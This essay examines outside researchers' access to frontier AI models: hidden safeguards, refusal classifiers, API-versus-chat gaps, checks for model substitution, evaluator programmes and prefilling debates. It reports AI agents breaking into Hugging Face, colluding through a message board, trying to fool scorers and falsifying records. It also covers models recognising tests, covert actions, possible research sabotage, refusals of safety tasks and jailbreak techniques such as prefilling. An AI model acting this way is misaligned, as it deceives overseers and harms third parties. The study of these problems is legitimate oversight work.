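The paragraph drew angry responses within hours. Goldman (2026) collected several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "anti-science" and objected to losing access to a leading model without being told. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, thought it gave credibility to the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that medical researchers also build AI models. Goldman adds that safety experts who usually side with Anthropic joined the criticism.

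Jeremy Howard, who runs the non-profit research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. This is a good reply to the claim that the safeguard slows AI development overall, but a weaker one to Anthropic's narrower worry about developers with poor safeguards.

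Others accepted the restriction and objected only to the secrecy. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated views, and the hidden safeguard as the damaging part. Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic was entitled to stop others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if its motive was partly competitive, but he considered hiding the intervention a serious mistake.

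On 10 June, in statements to Wired and Fortune, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 in the apps, and the API gives a reason for refusing them. Anthropic revised the system card the next day. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

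(Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original policy as silently switching to a less capable model. The original system card ruled that out, since Fable 5 itself would have given the weaker answer.)

Research on AI development would have suffered most. A group might have wanted to measure how much Fable 5 could help someone train a frontier model, which is among the dangers safety researchers worry about. The safeguard would have lowered the model's scores on those tasks, so the group might have reported that the model posed little danger of this kind. That could be true of the product as long as the safeguard held, but the group would have been wrong to conclude it about the model itself.

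The group could not easily have discovered the problem either. If weakening the answers cut the success rate from 60% to 50%, the group would need about 390 affected tasks and 390 equally difficult unaffected ones for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It would also have to guess which tasks the classifier flagged.

### What the refusal categories separate

Anthropic's API now gives a category for most of the requests that its classifiers refuse.

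| Category | What the request might help with |
|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other cyberattacks |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model's hidden reasoning |
| general_harms | Anything else that Anthropic's usage policy restricts |
| None given | Refusals that fit no named category |

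With these labels, a researcher can report how many questions each classifier blocked and whether the blocks were uneven across the groups being compared. For instance, in a test of whether a model treats nurses and engineers differently, a cyber classifier might block more of the engineers' questions, and without the labels that would look like bias in the model.

The labels also help researchers distinguish blocks by a classifier from refusals by the model. According to an early Anthropic guide to Fable 5, both can have the same "refusal" status, and the category identifies the classifier responsible. That guide listed only three categories, so a study that Anthropic's customers ran in June may have less detailed labels than one they ran in the autumn. A model can also decline in ordinary prose, and then the researcher has to read the reply or have another model read it.

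A refusal's category doesn't show whether the classifier was right. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger most of these classifiers, but its guide gives no error rates. It charges for early refusals in reasoning_extraction, bio and frontier_llm, the categories with few false positives, but not in cyber or general_harms. This suggests that the cyber and general_harms classifiers make more mistakes. Auditors can estimate the error rates themselves by sending harmless questions on the same subjects.

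Inspect, UK AISI's software for running tests, now records a block as "content_filter" along with its category and explanation, and the documentation shows how to name a fallback model. A researcher who wants to measure Fable 5 alone should leave the fallback off and report the blocked questions separately.

### When the model refuses safety research

The model itself can refuse to take part in a study. Opus 4.6 refused 26% of UK AISI's safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5.

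Refusals shrink an auditor's sample. Suppose an auditor gives a model 100 tasks to see whether it sabotages safety research, and finds no sabotage. At Opus 4.6's refusal rate, the model would have attempted 74 tasks, and the auditor could be 95% confident that it sabotages fewer than about 4% of the tasks it accepts. At Sonnet 4.5's rate, it would have attempted 38, and the limit would rise to about 8%. Neither result covers the refused tasks, where the model might have behaved differently if it had accepted them.

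Researchers also use Claude to write test questions and judge other models' replies. If it refuses the more alarming requests, the tests will be skewed towards milder questions. The fall to 26% therefore helps safety researchers, although a quarter of tasks is still a lot to lose.

The frontier_llm classifier could add to these losses. Anthropic says it targets a narrow set of activities and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. But some safety experiments involve training models, and the code for that can resemble code for building a product. A researcher who gets a frontier_llm refusal at least knows the classifier was responsible. Rewording a request might work when the model itself refuses, but the researcher may need an exemption from Anthropic to get past the classifier.

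### The API and the chat app

Most people use a model through a chat app, which adds its own instructions, tools and filters. Auditors mostly use the API because they can automate it. Two studies of ChatGPT found that results from one don't necessarily hold for the other.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Another model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half ran through the API and half through the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand. The team scored each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

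GPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. On the website, GPT-4o's score was three times GPT-5's. An API test would have overstated the improvement, because it would have put GPT-4o's score at close to six times GPT-5's or more. OpenAI had described the API versions as suitable for evaluating the chat models.

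Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). But using a model as the grader gave the same main results, and the largest differences seem too big for disagreement between graders to explain. Kirgis and colleagues also retested one API model two months later and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Even a study that uses only the API may therefore describe a model that has since changed under the same name.

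In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each, through both the API and ChatGPT. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were longer (377 words on average, compared with 268) and easier to read. They also included an invitation to continue the conversation more often, 98% of the time compared with 71% through the API. With GPT-5.4, invitations were less common on ChatGPT (67%) than through the API (99%). Because the difference changed direction between models, no fixed correction could convert API results into chat results.

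The medical content differed less between the two interfaces. Their answers shared slightly fewer clinical concepts than repeated answers from the same interface, and they recommended similar levels of care. An API test might therefore be good enough to check whether GPT-5.3 recommends hospital care when it should, but not how it communicates with patients. Pu and colleagues used single questions, without the stored memories or medical records that could widen the gap in ordinary use. They want regulators to require developers of health chatbots to let researchers reproduce the consumer version through an API.

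### Checking which model is answering

Researchers who reach a model through an intermediary have to trust that the intermediary runs the model they asked for. A dishonest intermediary could charge for an expensive model and use a cheaper one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check, based on facts so obscure that a model has only partly learned them.

1. The auditor asks the genuine model for obscure facts with numerical answers, such as the length of a little-known bridge.
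2. The auditor asks about each fact again with different wordings and settings, and keeps only those where the model repeats its answer. A wrong answer works as well as a right one, provided the model keeps giving it.
3. The auditor asks the genuine model once more to see how often it departs from its stored answers.
4. The auditor puts the same questions to the intermediary and checks whether the answers differ more often than the genuine model's own variation can explain.

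For example, suppose the genuine model's answers differ from its stored answers on 8 of 100 questions. To allow for sampling error, the method takes a 99% upper confidence limit on that rate, about 17%. It then flags the intermediary if 24 or more of 100 answers differ, since a 17% rate would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that could plausibly benefit an intermediary and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models. A check on GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the auditor has prepared the questions. When Fang and colleagues checked 28 models offered on six platforms, 7 failed. A 5% false alarm rate would explain only one or two of those failures. An intermediary might also have added instructions or run the genuine model in an unusual way, so the failures don't prove fraud.

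An intermediary could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations, a version of the method that repeats the questions detected this 95% of the time when the intermediary diverted as few as 15% of requests. This version would miss an intermediary that recognised the test questions and sent them to the genuine model.

None of this would have exposed the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. The method compares an intermediary with the official API, and Anthropic had altered the official API itself. Questions about bridges also wouldn't have triggered the safeguard. An auditor could save the genuine model's answers and repeat the test months later to detect an undisclosed update, but a change limited to one subject would probably go unnoticed.

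### Disclosures that would make results usable

The most useful disclosure is a label on each reply showing whether the provider blocked or altered it, the category of reason, and which model wrote it. Anthropic now provides this for its classifiers. Attackers can use the label to learn which wordings get through, so the provider may need a broader classifier that blocks more harmless requests. This tradeoff is usually good for research, because an auditor can count blocked questions but can't correct for hidden changes.

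Other disclosures would give an attacker much less help:

- The dates on which a classifier or model changed would show whether two studies tested the same system.
- The share of harmless requests that each classifier blocks would help researchers interpret refusals.
- The settings that a chat app adds would help them judge how far API results apply to it.

A company might still insist that one safeguard works only if customers can't see it in action. It could then announce which subjects the safeguard covers and tell each customer, some weeks later, how many replies it had altered. If a researcher sent 1,000 questions and later learned that the company had weakened 40 of the answers, the score could be at most 4 percentage points too low. An attacker would get one delayed total instead of a verdict on every attempt. (The company would have to withhold or round small totals, or an attacker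 could test one wording per account.)

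## Special access for researchers, institutes and evaluators

A provider that considers a feature too risky for the public can still offer it to people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both support outside researchers, but the programmes that ordinary researchers can apply to only pay for use of the public API. Under separate agreements, both companies have given a few institutes and evaluators far more access than customers get. This access has included raw reasoning, unfiltered models and unreleased versions. Anthropic's researcher programme doesn't restore prefilling on the newer Claude models, and the models Anthropic reserves for verified customers don't support it either.

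### Structured access

Academics call this kind of arrangement structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides what each user may do with it. This gives the developer more control than publishing the weights, and more flexibility than offering everyone the same API. Anthropic could, for example, let a university prefill Claude's replies for six months, log the requests, and end the arrangement if someone misused it.

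Casper and colleagues argue for white-box audits and suggest protecting this deeper access with technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor might study a model's activations through an interface that doesn't allow downloads, work in a secure room at the company, and sign a confidentiality agreement.

### Free use of the public API

According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company gives successful applicants $1,000 in API credits to study safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. The credits work only on its standard models, and the programme doesn't include unreleased models or fine-tuning. Participants have to follow the same usage policy as everyone else.

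OpenAI has a similar scheme, which offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months on any publicly available model, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants must have an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or belong to a non-profit that does research, so unaffiliated researchers don't qualify. Neither company mentions a right to review what participants publish.

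A budget of $1,000 is enough for some work, such as the contamination audit of five commercial models, which cost at most $133. But on Claude Opus 5.5 it buys only 250,000 replies of 200 tokens, and fewer if the model also generates reasoning tokens. With that many replies, a researcher would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies.

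Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. OpenAI reviews them every three months and takes another four to six weeks to issue credits, so a researcher who applies in early April might get them in July or August. Anthropic says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, and it doesn't explain rejections or reply to unsuccessful applicants. That is understandable at such volumes, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the company rejects critics more often than admirers.

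Larger grants exist for other purposes. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project for research that uses Claude as a tool. OpenAI (2026) set up a safety fellowship that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI's staff, but no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

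### Verified customers and retired models

Verification works better for people who need answers on a restricted subject. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, only to organisations it has verified through schemes such as its Cyber Verification Program. A verified security company can therefore get help that Fable's classifiers might block.

An auditor gains less from access to Mythos 5.2, because the supplier experiment is impossible on both that model and Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 always thinks before it answers and rejects prefills, and Anthropic applies the check on edited conversations to every account that uses the model.

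Some verified scientists are still subject to the classifiers. Anthropic checks that scientists who register for its team plan lead a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution, but it still limits biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models. The Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the same knowledge could help someone cause harm.

Retired models are a partial exception. Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 on the API by request and says it intends to grant access liberally, although it doesn't promise to do the same for later models. It also has a form for requesting certain other retired models in special cases, at the normal price. Access to retired models is the closest thing to a published way to regain prefilling, since Anthropic withdrew the feature only from new models and the old ones presumably still accept it. This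 access could become important for replication, because once Anthropic retires Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models in the main prefill awareness experiment, nobody outside the company can repeat the work on it without special permission.

### A few days before release

Government institutes and specialist evaluators sometimes test a model before the public can use it. Anthropic gave UK AISI an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and let the institute choose what to test. The institute spent three working days testing mainly whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case in which it did.

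In a statement included in Anthropic's system card, UK AISI cautioned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident of not getting caught. The institute had tried only a limited number of scenarios. When shown a single conversation, Opus 4.6 recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The statement doesn't mention whether the institute could prefill replies, switch off thinking or read the raw reasoning, so readers can't tell how rigorously it could test the model.

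Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test, Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. Those experiments would have taken a long time to develop, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic agreed on a summary stating that the work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment. This summary was much better than a reassuring one, but Anthropic released the model without the answer Apollo had set out to find.

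More time would have helped, and a different kind of access might have too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers can't run this experiment because they can't write into the model's reasoning.

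Apollo therefore asks for access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, intermediate activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposes that companies give outside evaluators access equivalent to what their own safety teams relied on, unless they can show the evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the o3 result is a good argument for it. The rule would normally require Anthropic to let evaluators weaken Opus 4.6's sense of being tested, because its own researchers did so before the release.

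Evaluators sometimes get access to a model with a filter turned off. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off and reported on it in September 2026. With the classifiers on, the institute would have been partly measuring the filter instead of the model.

Even a long test of the finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that companies use their models internally before selling them, and that a misaligned model could do serious damage in that period. An incident in July 2026 made this argument hard to dismiss.

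### Reading the agents' reasoning after the Hugging Face breach

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access.

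The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. The investigators had the raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs, in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and gave their reasons for joining anyway. With only a record of the agents' actions, the investigators would have had to guess much more about the agents' motives.

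Access also improved because the investigators asked. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor basis for judging agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, with some overlap, from agents that had interacted with the board, whether or not they attacked. METR then estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

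The investigators needed a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help them read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with this work too. OpenAI switched the classifiers off for them, which METR called crucial. The investigators used about $400,000 in free API credits, 400 times the usual grant from Anthropic's researcher programme.

Other limits stayed in place:

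- The investigators couldn't send questions to the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves.
- The agreement covered seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

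METR had wanted a wider inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR believes that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and that this could take weeks or months.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Under the agreement on the Hugging Face investigation, METR could always describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

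An earlier METR project gave companies less control in one respect, because they had no right to approve the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models in February and March 2026, with access to the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation very hard to stop. The companies could still redact their own non-public information. Each could also leave the project silently before approving any disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

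METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In the Hugging Face report, it adds that it was aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases. Still, a company that can refuse to invite an evaluator back has some influence over it, even if the company never asks for a change.

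Funding evaluators is a separate problem. METR says on its website, in *Featured Research*, that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies provide free access and tokens. Few organisations can work on those terms. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay evaluators and said they needed a viable business model.

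### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

Anthropic explained why it gives independent evaluators special access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. By 15 October, Anthropic had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

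Accenture is a questionable choice of evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own a stake in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on one client. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding and access are unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

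OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, one of the four, gave more detail about its task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises all four.

| Assessor | What it will investigate | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; training data and results, unreleased models, monitoring systems |
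| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then the company's monitoring | Versions saved during the run, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site with the internal tests |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise while a model is training | The model's internals |

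Apollo has far more access to OpenAI's models than any customer. It can question versions of a model from partway through training and read available reasoning from the training runs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Comparing versions from different stages of training might show when an unwanted behaviour began, which a pre-release test of the kind Apollo attempted on Opus 4.6 can't do.

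OpenAI keeps a lot of control over what Apollo can learn and publish. It can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it agreed not to hide anything just because it looks bad. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) rightly treats this right to describe the restrictions as an essential part of the deal, since without it readers couldn't judge how much a finding of no subversion meant.

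Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI hadn't met the commitment. He thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

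OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, but the assessors still have only selected access, which is less than an employee has.

A dispute in October made the limits on conversations more worrying. OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to outside assessors. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but if employees believe they could be fired for talking to an evaluator,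 evaluators won't learn much from a right to interview them.

### Which features come back

Ordinary researchers who want a missing feature back get very little from any of these routes.

| Feature | Researcher credit programmes | Verified customers using Mythos 5.2 | Institutes and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling on newer Claude models | No | No | Not public |
| Raw reasoning | No | No | METR at four companies; Apollo Research at OpenAI |
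| Safety classifiers off | No | For some restricted subjects | UK AISI and METR at OpenAI |
| Fine-tuning | Not on Claude | No | Not public |
| Unreleased versions | No | No | UK AISI, Apollo Research and METR |
| Model internals | No | No | Goodfire at OpenAI |

The gap in special access to prefilling is odd because prefilling would be one of the easiest features to restore. Anthropic still offers it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so allowing it for a few outside accounts on newer models would probably take little engineering. Fine-tuning needs more work because the company has to run the training and store the result. Access to model internals needs staff who can help outsiders use unfamiliar tools.

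### Suspended accounts and the case for a safe harbour

A researcher without a special agreement also faces risks. OpenAI and Anthropic customers agree not to reverse-engineer the companies' services, and some audits closely resemble reverse-engineering. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission when they recovered the final layer of two of its models. A group that did the same without permission could lose its account or be sued.

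Suspension is the more likely of the two, because testing whether a model refuses harmful requests involves sending it many of them. Anthropic says its enforcement team acts whenever an organisation's activity reaches certain violation rates, and that this applies to participants in its researcher programme too. It also advises research programmes with many members to share one account, so one person's red-teaming could cut off everyone's access. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let platforms identify their end customers so that it can restrict one without restricting the rest. It designed these for businesses that resell access, but they might also suit a university.

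Anthropic offers two alternatives. Researchers who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of weaknesses, and people who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to request an exemption. OpenAI tells suspended researchers to appeal if they think it made a mistake. An appeal may eventually restore the account, but it doesn't help much with a conference deadline. Researchers who fear suspension may also avoid the most useful tests.

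Some researchers have proposed a safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people or close their accounts for studying its models in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. But a criminal can also claim to be doing research. A university or other independent body could vouch for people in advance, or review suspensions afterwards, so that the company wouldn't be the only judge of its critics. A safe harbour would not restore API features that a company has removed.

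### What the EU can demand

European law makes some access compulsory. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether its provider complies with the law if the information it has requested isn't sufficient. It can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. It can fine a provider that refuses. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

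The power belongs to the Commission, so a university can't use it unless the Commission appoints the university's staff as experts. Access through an API would give the Commission little if it meant the API that customers use. The reference to other technical means should let the Commission ask for prefilling, raw reasoning or activations, though a provider might dispute whether a given request was appropriate.

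A voluntary code of practice adds some detail for companies that sign it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. For companies' internal evaluation teams, the code counts raw reasoning, activations, gradients and logits as part of adequate access where appropriate. For outsiders, it calls on companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, the models' reasoning, and versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to ones already assessed are exempt from this outside access. Under the code's safe harbour, companies shouldn't retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators if they follow certain rules.

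In theory, this would solve much of the problem, but the code leaves open how many evaluators are enough and what access is appropriate in each case, and companies choose the evaluators by their own published criteria. The two credit programmes don't offer the reasoning or the less restricted versions. Apollo wants the EU to issue guidelines specifying the access an evaluator should get, which would at least make it possible to tell when a company has fallen short.

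### Selection and replication

Companies have practical reasons to give special access to people they know. An employee can vouch for a collaborator much faster than a committee can investigate a stranger, and giving access to the wrong person could expose trade secrets or help a criminal. But Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators favours people with contacts at the company, who may also be less inclined to criticise it. A doctoral student at a small university who has a good idea but no such contacts can apply for $1,000 and use the same restricted API as everyone else.

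Embedding evaluators makes this worse because it takes so much staff time. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, a total of 24 person-months, which only an established organisation can spare. The September pledges therefore add scrutiny of the companies but do little for the wider group of researchers who used to work through the API.

Special access also makes replication harder. When Lau and colleagues published their contamination audit, anyone could repeat it on the same models for about $133 while those models remained available. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun METR's analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts without OpenAI's permission. This is a serious weakness here because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents and found that they made mistakes it hadn't noticed for some time. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents under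 investigation had falsified as experiments. METR disclosed all of this, but readers still have to trust its judgment that the remaining errors don't matter.

OpenAI could let a second vetted team analyse the same transcripts, which would require little disclosure beyond what the company has already made. For features such as prefilling, a provcould give any qualified group the same temporary access that the first group had, so that others could repeat a published experiment. With either step, other researchers would catch mistakes that the first team might miss, though the research would still not be fully open.

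### A risk that grows with each grant

Each new user with special access might leak something or have their account stolen. Suppose each grant of access has a 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 5% with five grants and about 63% with 100. Vetting can lower the 1%, but a company that wants to admit hundreds of researchers has to lower it a great deal to keep the overall risk low.

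The harm from a leak depends on the feature. If someone steals an account that can prefill replies, the company can switch the feature off as soon as it notices, and the thief keeps only what the model wrote before then. But the company can't recover a large collection of raw reasoning once someone has copied it, and a competitor could train on it for years. Stolen weights would be worse still. Giving 100 groups prefilling could therefore be safer than giving five groups files of raw reasoning to keep.

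Companies keep the more dangerous kinds of access on site. OpenAI's assessors work in a secure environment at the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. This makes a leak less likely, but it excludes groups that can't spend weeks in San Francisco. Prefilling and sampling settings don't need a secure room, because the researcher sees only the model's ordinary output and the company can monitor every request.

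## Arguments over who should have the features

A provider can withdraw a risky feature from everyone outside the company, leave it open to all customers, or offer it only to certain people for certain purposes. Each option has defenders among people who care about AI safety. They disagree mostly about how much harm a restriction prevents once attackers switch to other methods, and how much research it prevents once researchers switch too. Nobody has measured either. Most of the arguments came up in a 2025 exchange about prefilling, before Anthropic withdrew the feature.

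### The LessWrong exchange

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team asked what Anthropic should be doing differently in *evhub's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, suggested disabling prefilling, which no model resisted perfectly as far as he knew. He wrote that OpenAI had disabled it for safety, although customers loved the extra control. He hoped the other major providers would follow in a "race to top", and thought that the longer some took to do so, the more likely everyone was to give up. But he was open to the argument that prefilling adds little to what other attacks can already do.

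Abhinav Pola agreed with him, calling the removal of prefilling "low-hanging fruit" for taking tools away from automated attackers. He had informally tested an old Claude model and found that it refused far less often when he put a long invented conversation before the request. But his test inserted complete messages, while Sanders was referring to unfinished replies and noted that OpenAI itself allowed customers to invent complete ones. Anthropic still allows this too, so Pola tested a feature that neither company had removed.

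Anthropic's side replied that the company allowed prefilling partly because it believed its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, were robust to it. Pola doubted that Anthropic's public test of the classifiers could show this, because the test seemed to allow only one invented conversation turn and real attacks typically use hundreds.

Another commenter voted against Sanders's suggestion, thinking there were probably ways to get the same protection that gave up less. This commenter didn't think companies should prioritize resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) yet, except as practice for later. They leaned towards letting the public use "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without refusing. Their main worry was that this would set a precedent, and companies might feel bound to do the same with much more powerful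 models.

The commenter accepted that a responsible company would probably need robust safeguards once its models were somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons. The commenter also thought that strong safeguards for the public, combined with helpful-only access for researchers, would probably pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even in 2025. But they expected measures like removing prefilling to reduce direct harm now and increase risk in the long term. The commenter didn't explain why, but given the emphasis on access for researchers, the most natural reading is that safety research would be lost.

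Sanders didn't discuss researchers, so his proposal doesn't rule out an exemption for them. The two sides disagreed about what the general public should get, and might have agreed on a version that let researchers keep prefilling. Anthropic later removed prefilling from Opus 4.6 without announcing any such exemption, and Sanders wrote that he was glad it was gone.

### The case for keeping features open

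The essay that O'Reilly reprinted defends general availability on behalf of developers. It accepts that prefilling gives attackers more options, but points out that many companies already screen prompts with a separate model, which could also screen prefills. It also treats reliability as a safety matter. If a hospital's software gives a wrong answer, its developers need token probabilities and full reasoning to find out why, so hiding these could make medical and legal software more dangerous.

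Researchers also have reason to prefer open features because nobody has to approve their work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a Knight First Amendment Institute proposal for legal protection of AI research, argued that gaps in company policies left well-meaning researchers to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk breaking the rules. Open features also let people try things that those running a programme would not have thought to fund.

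*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, makes a related argument about whole models. It cites Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February and still hadn't released to the public four months later. The author tentatively thinks an early release would have been better, because Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. The argument applies only partly to features, since a company that withholds prefilling still lets outsiders test the model in other ways.

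### The case for restricting by user and purpose

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager examine the minimum access that outside researchers need. They reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers, and found that lack of access often limits research but that the access needed varies greatly by field. They recommend a special research API. The variation between fields is a reason not to give all approved researchers the same set of features, since someone who studies rare outputs needs token probabilities but may have no use for fine-tuning.

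*Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post, proposes that safety groups outside AI companies should have roughly the same access to models as employees, mainly so that they can use the best models to speed up their own work. A commenter distinguished this from access for studying the models, for which fine-tuning, model internals and partial-turn prefilling matter much more. The commenter thought the two kinds of access were about equally important.

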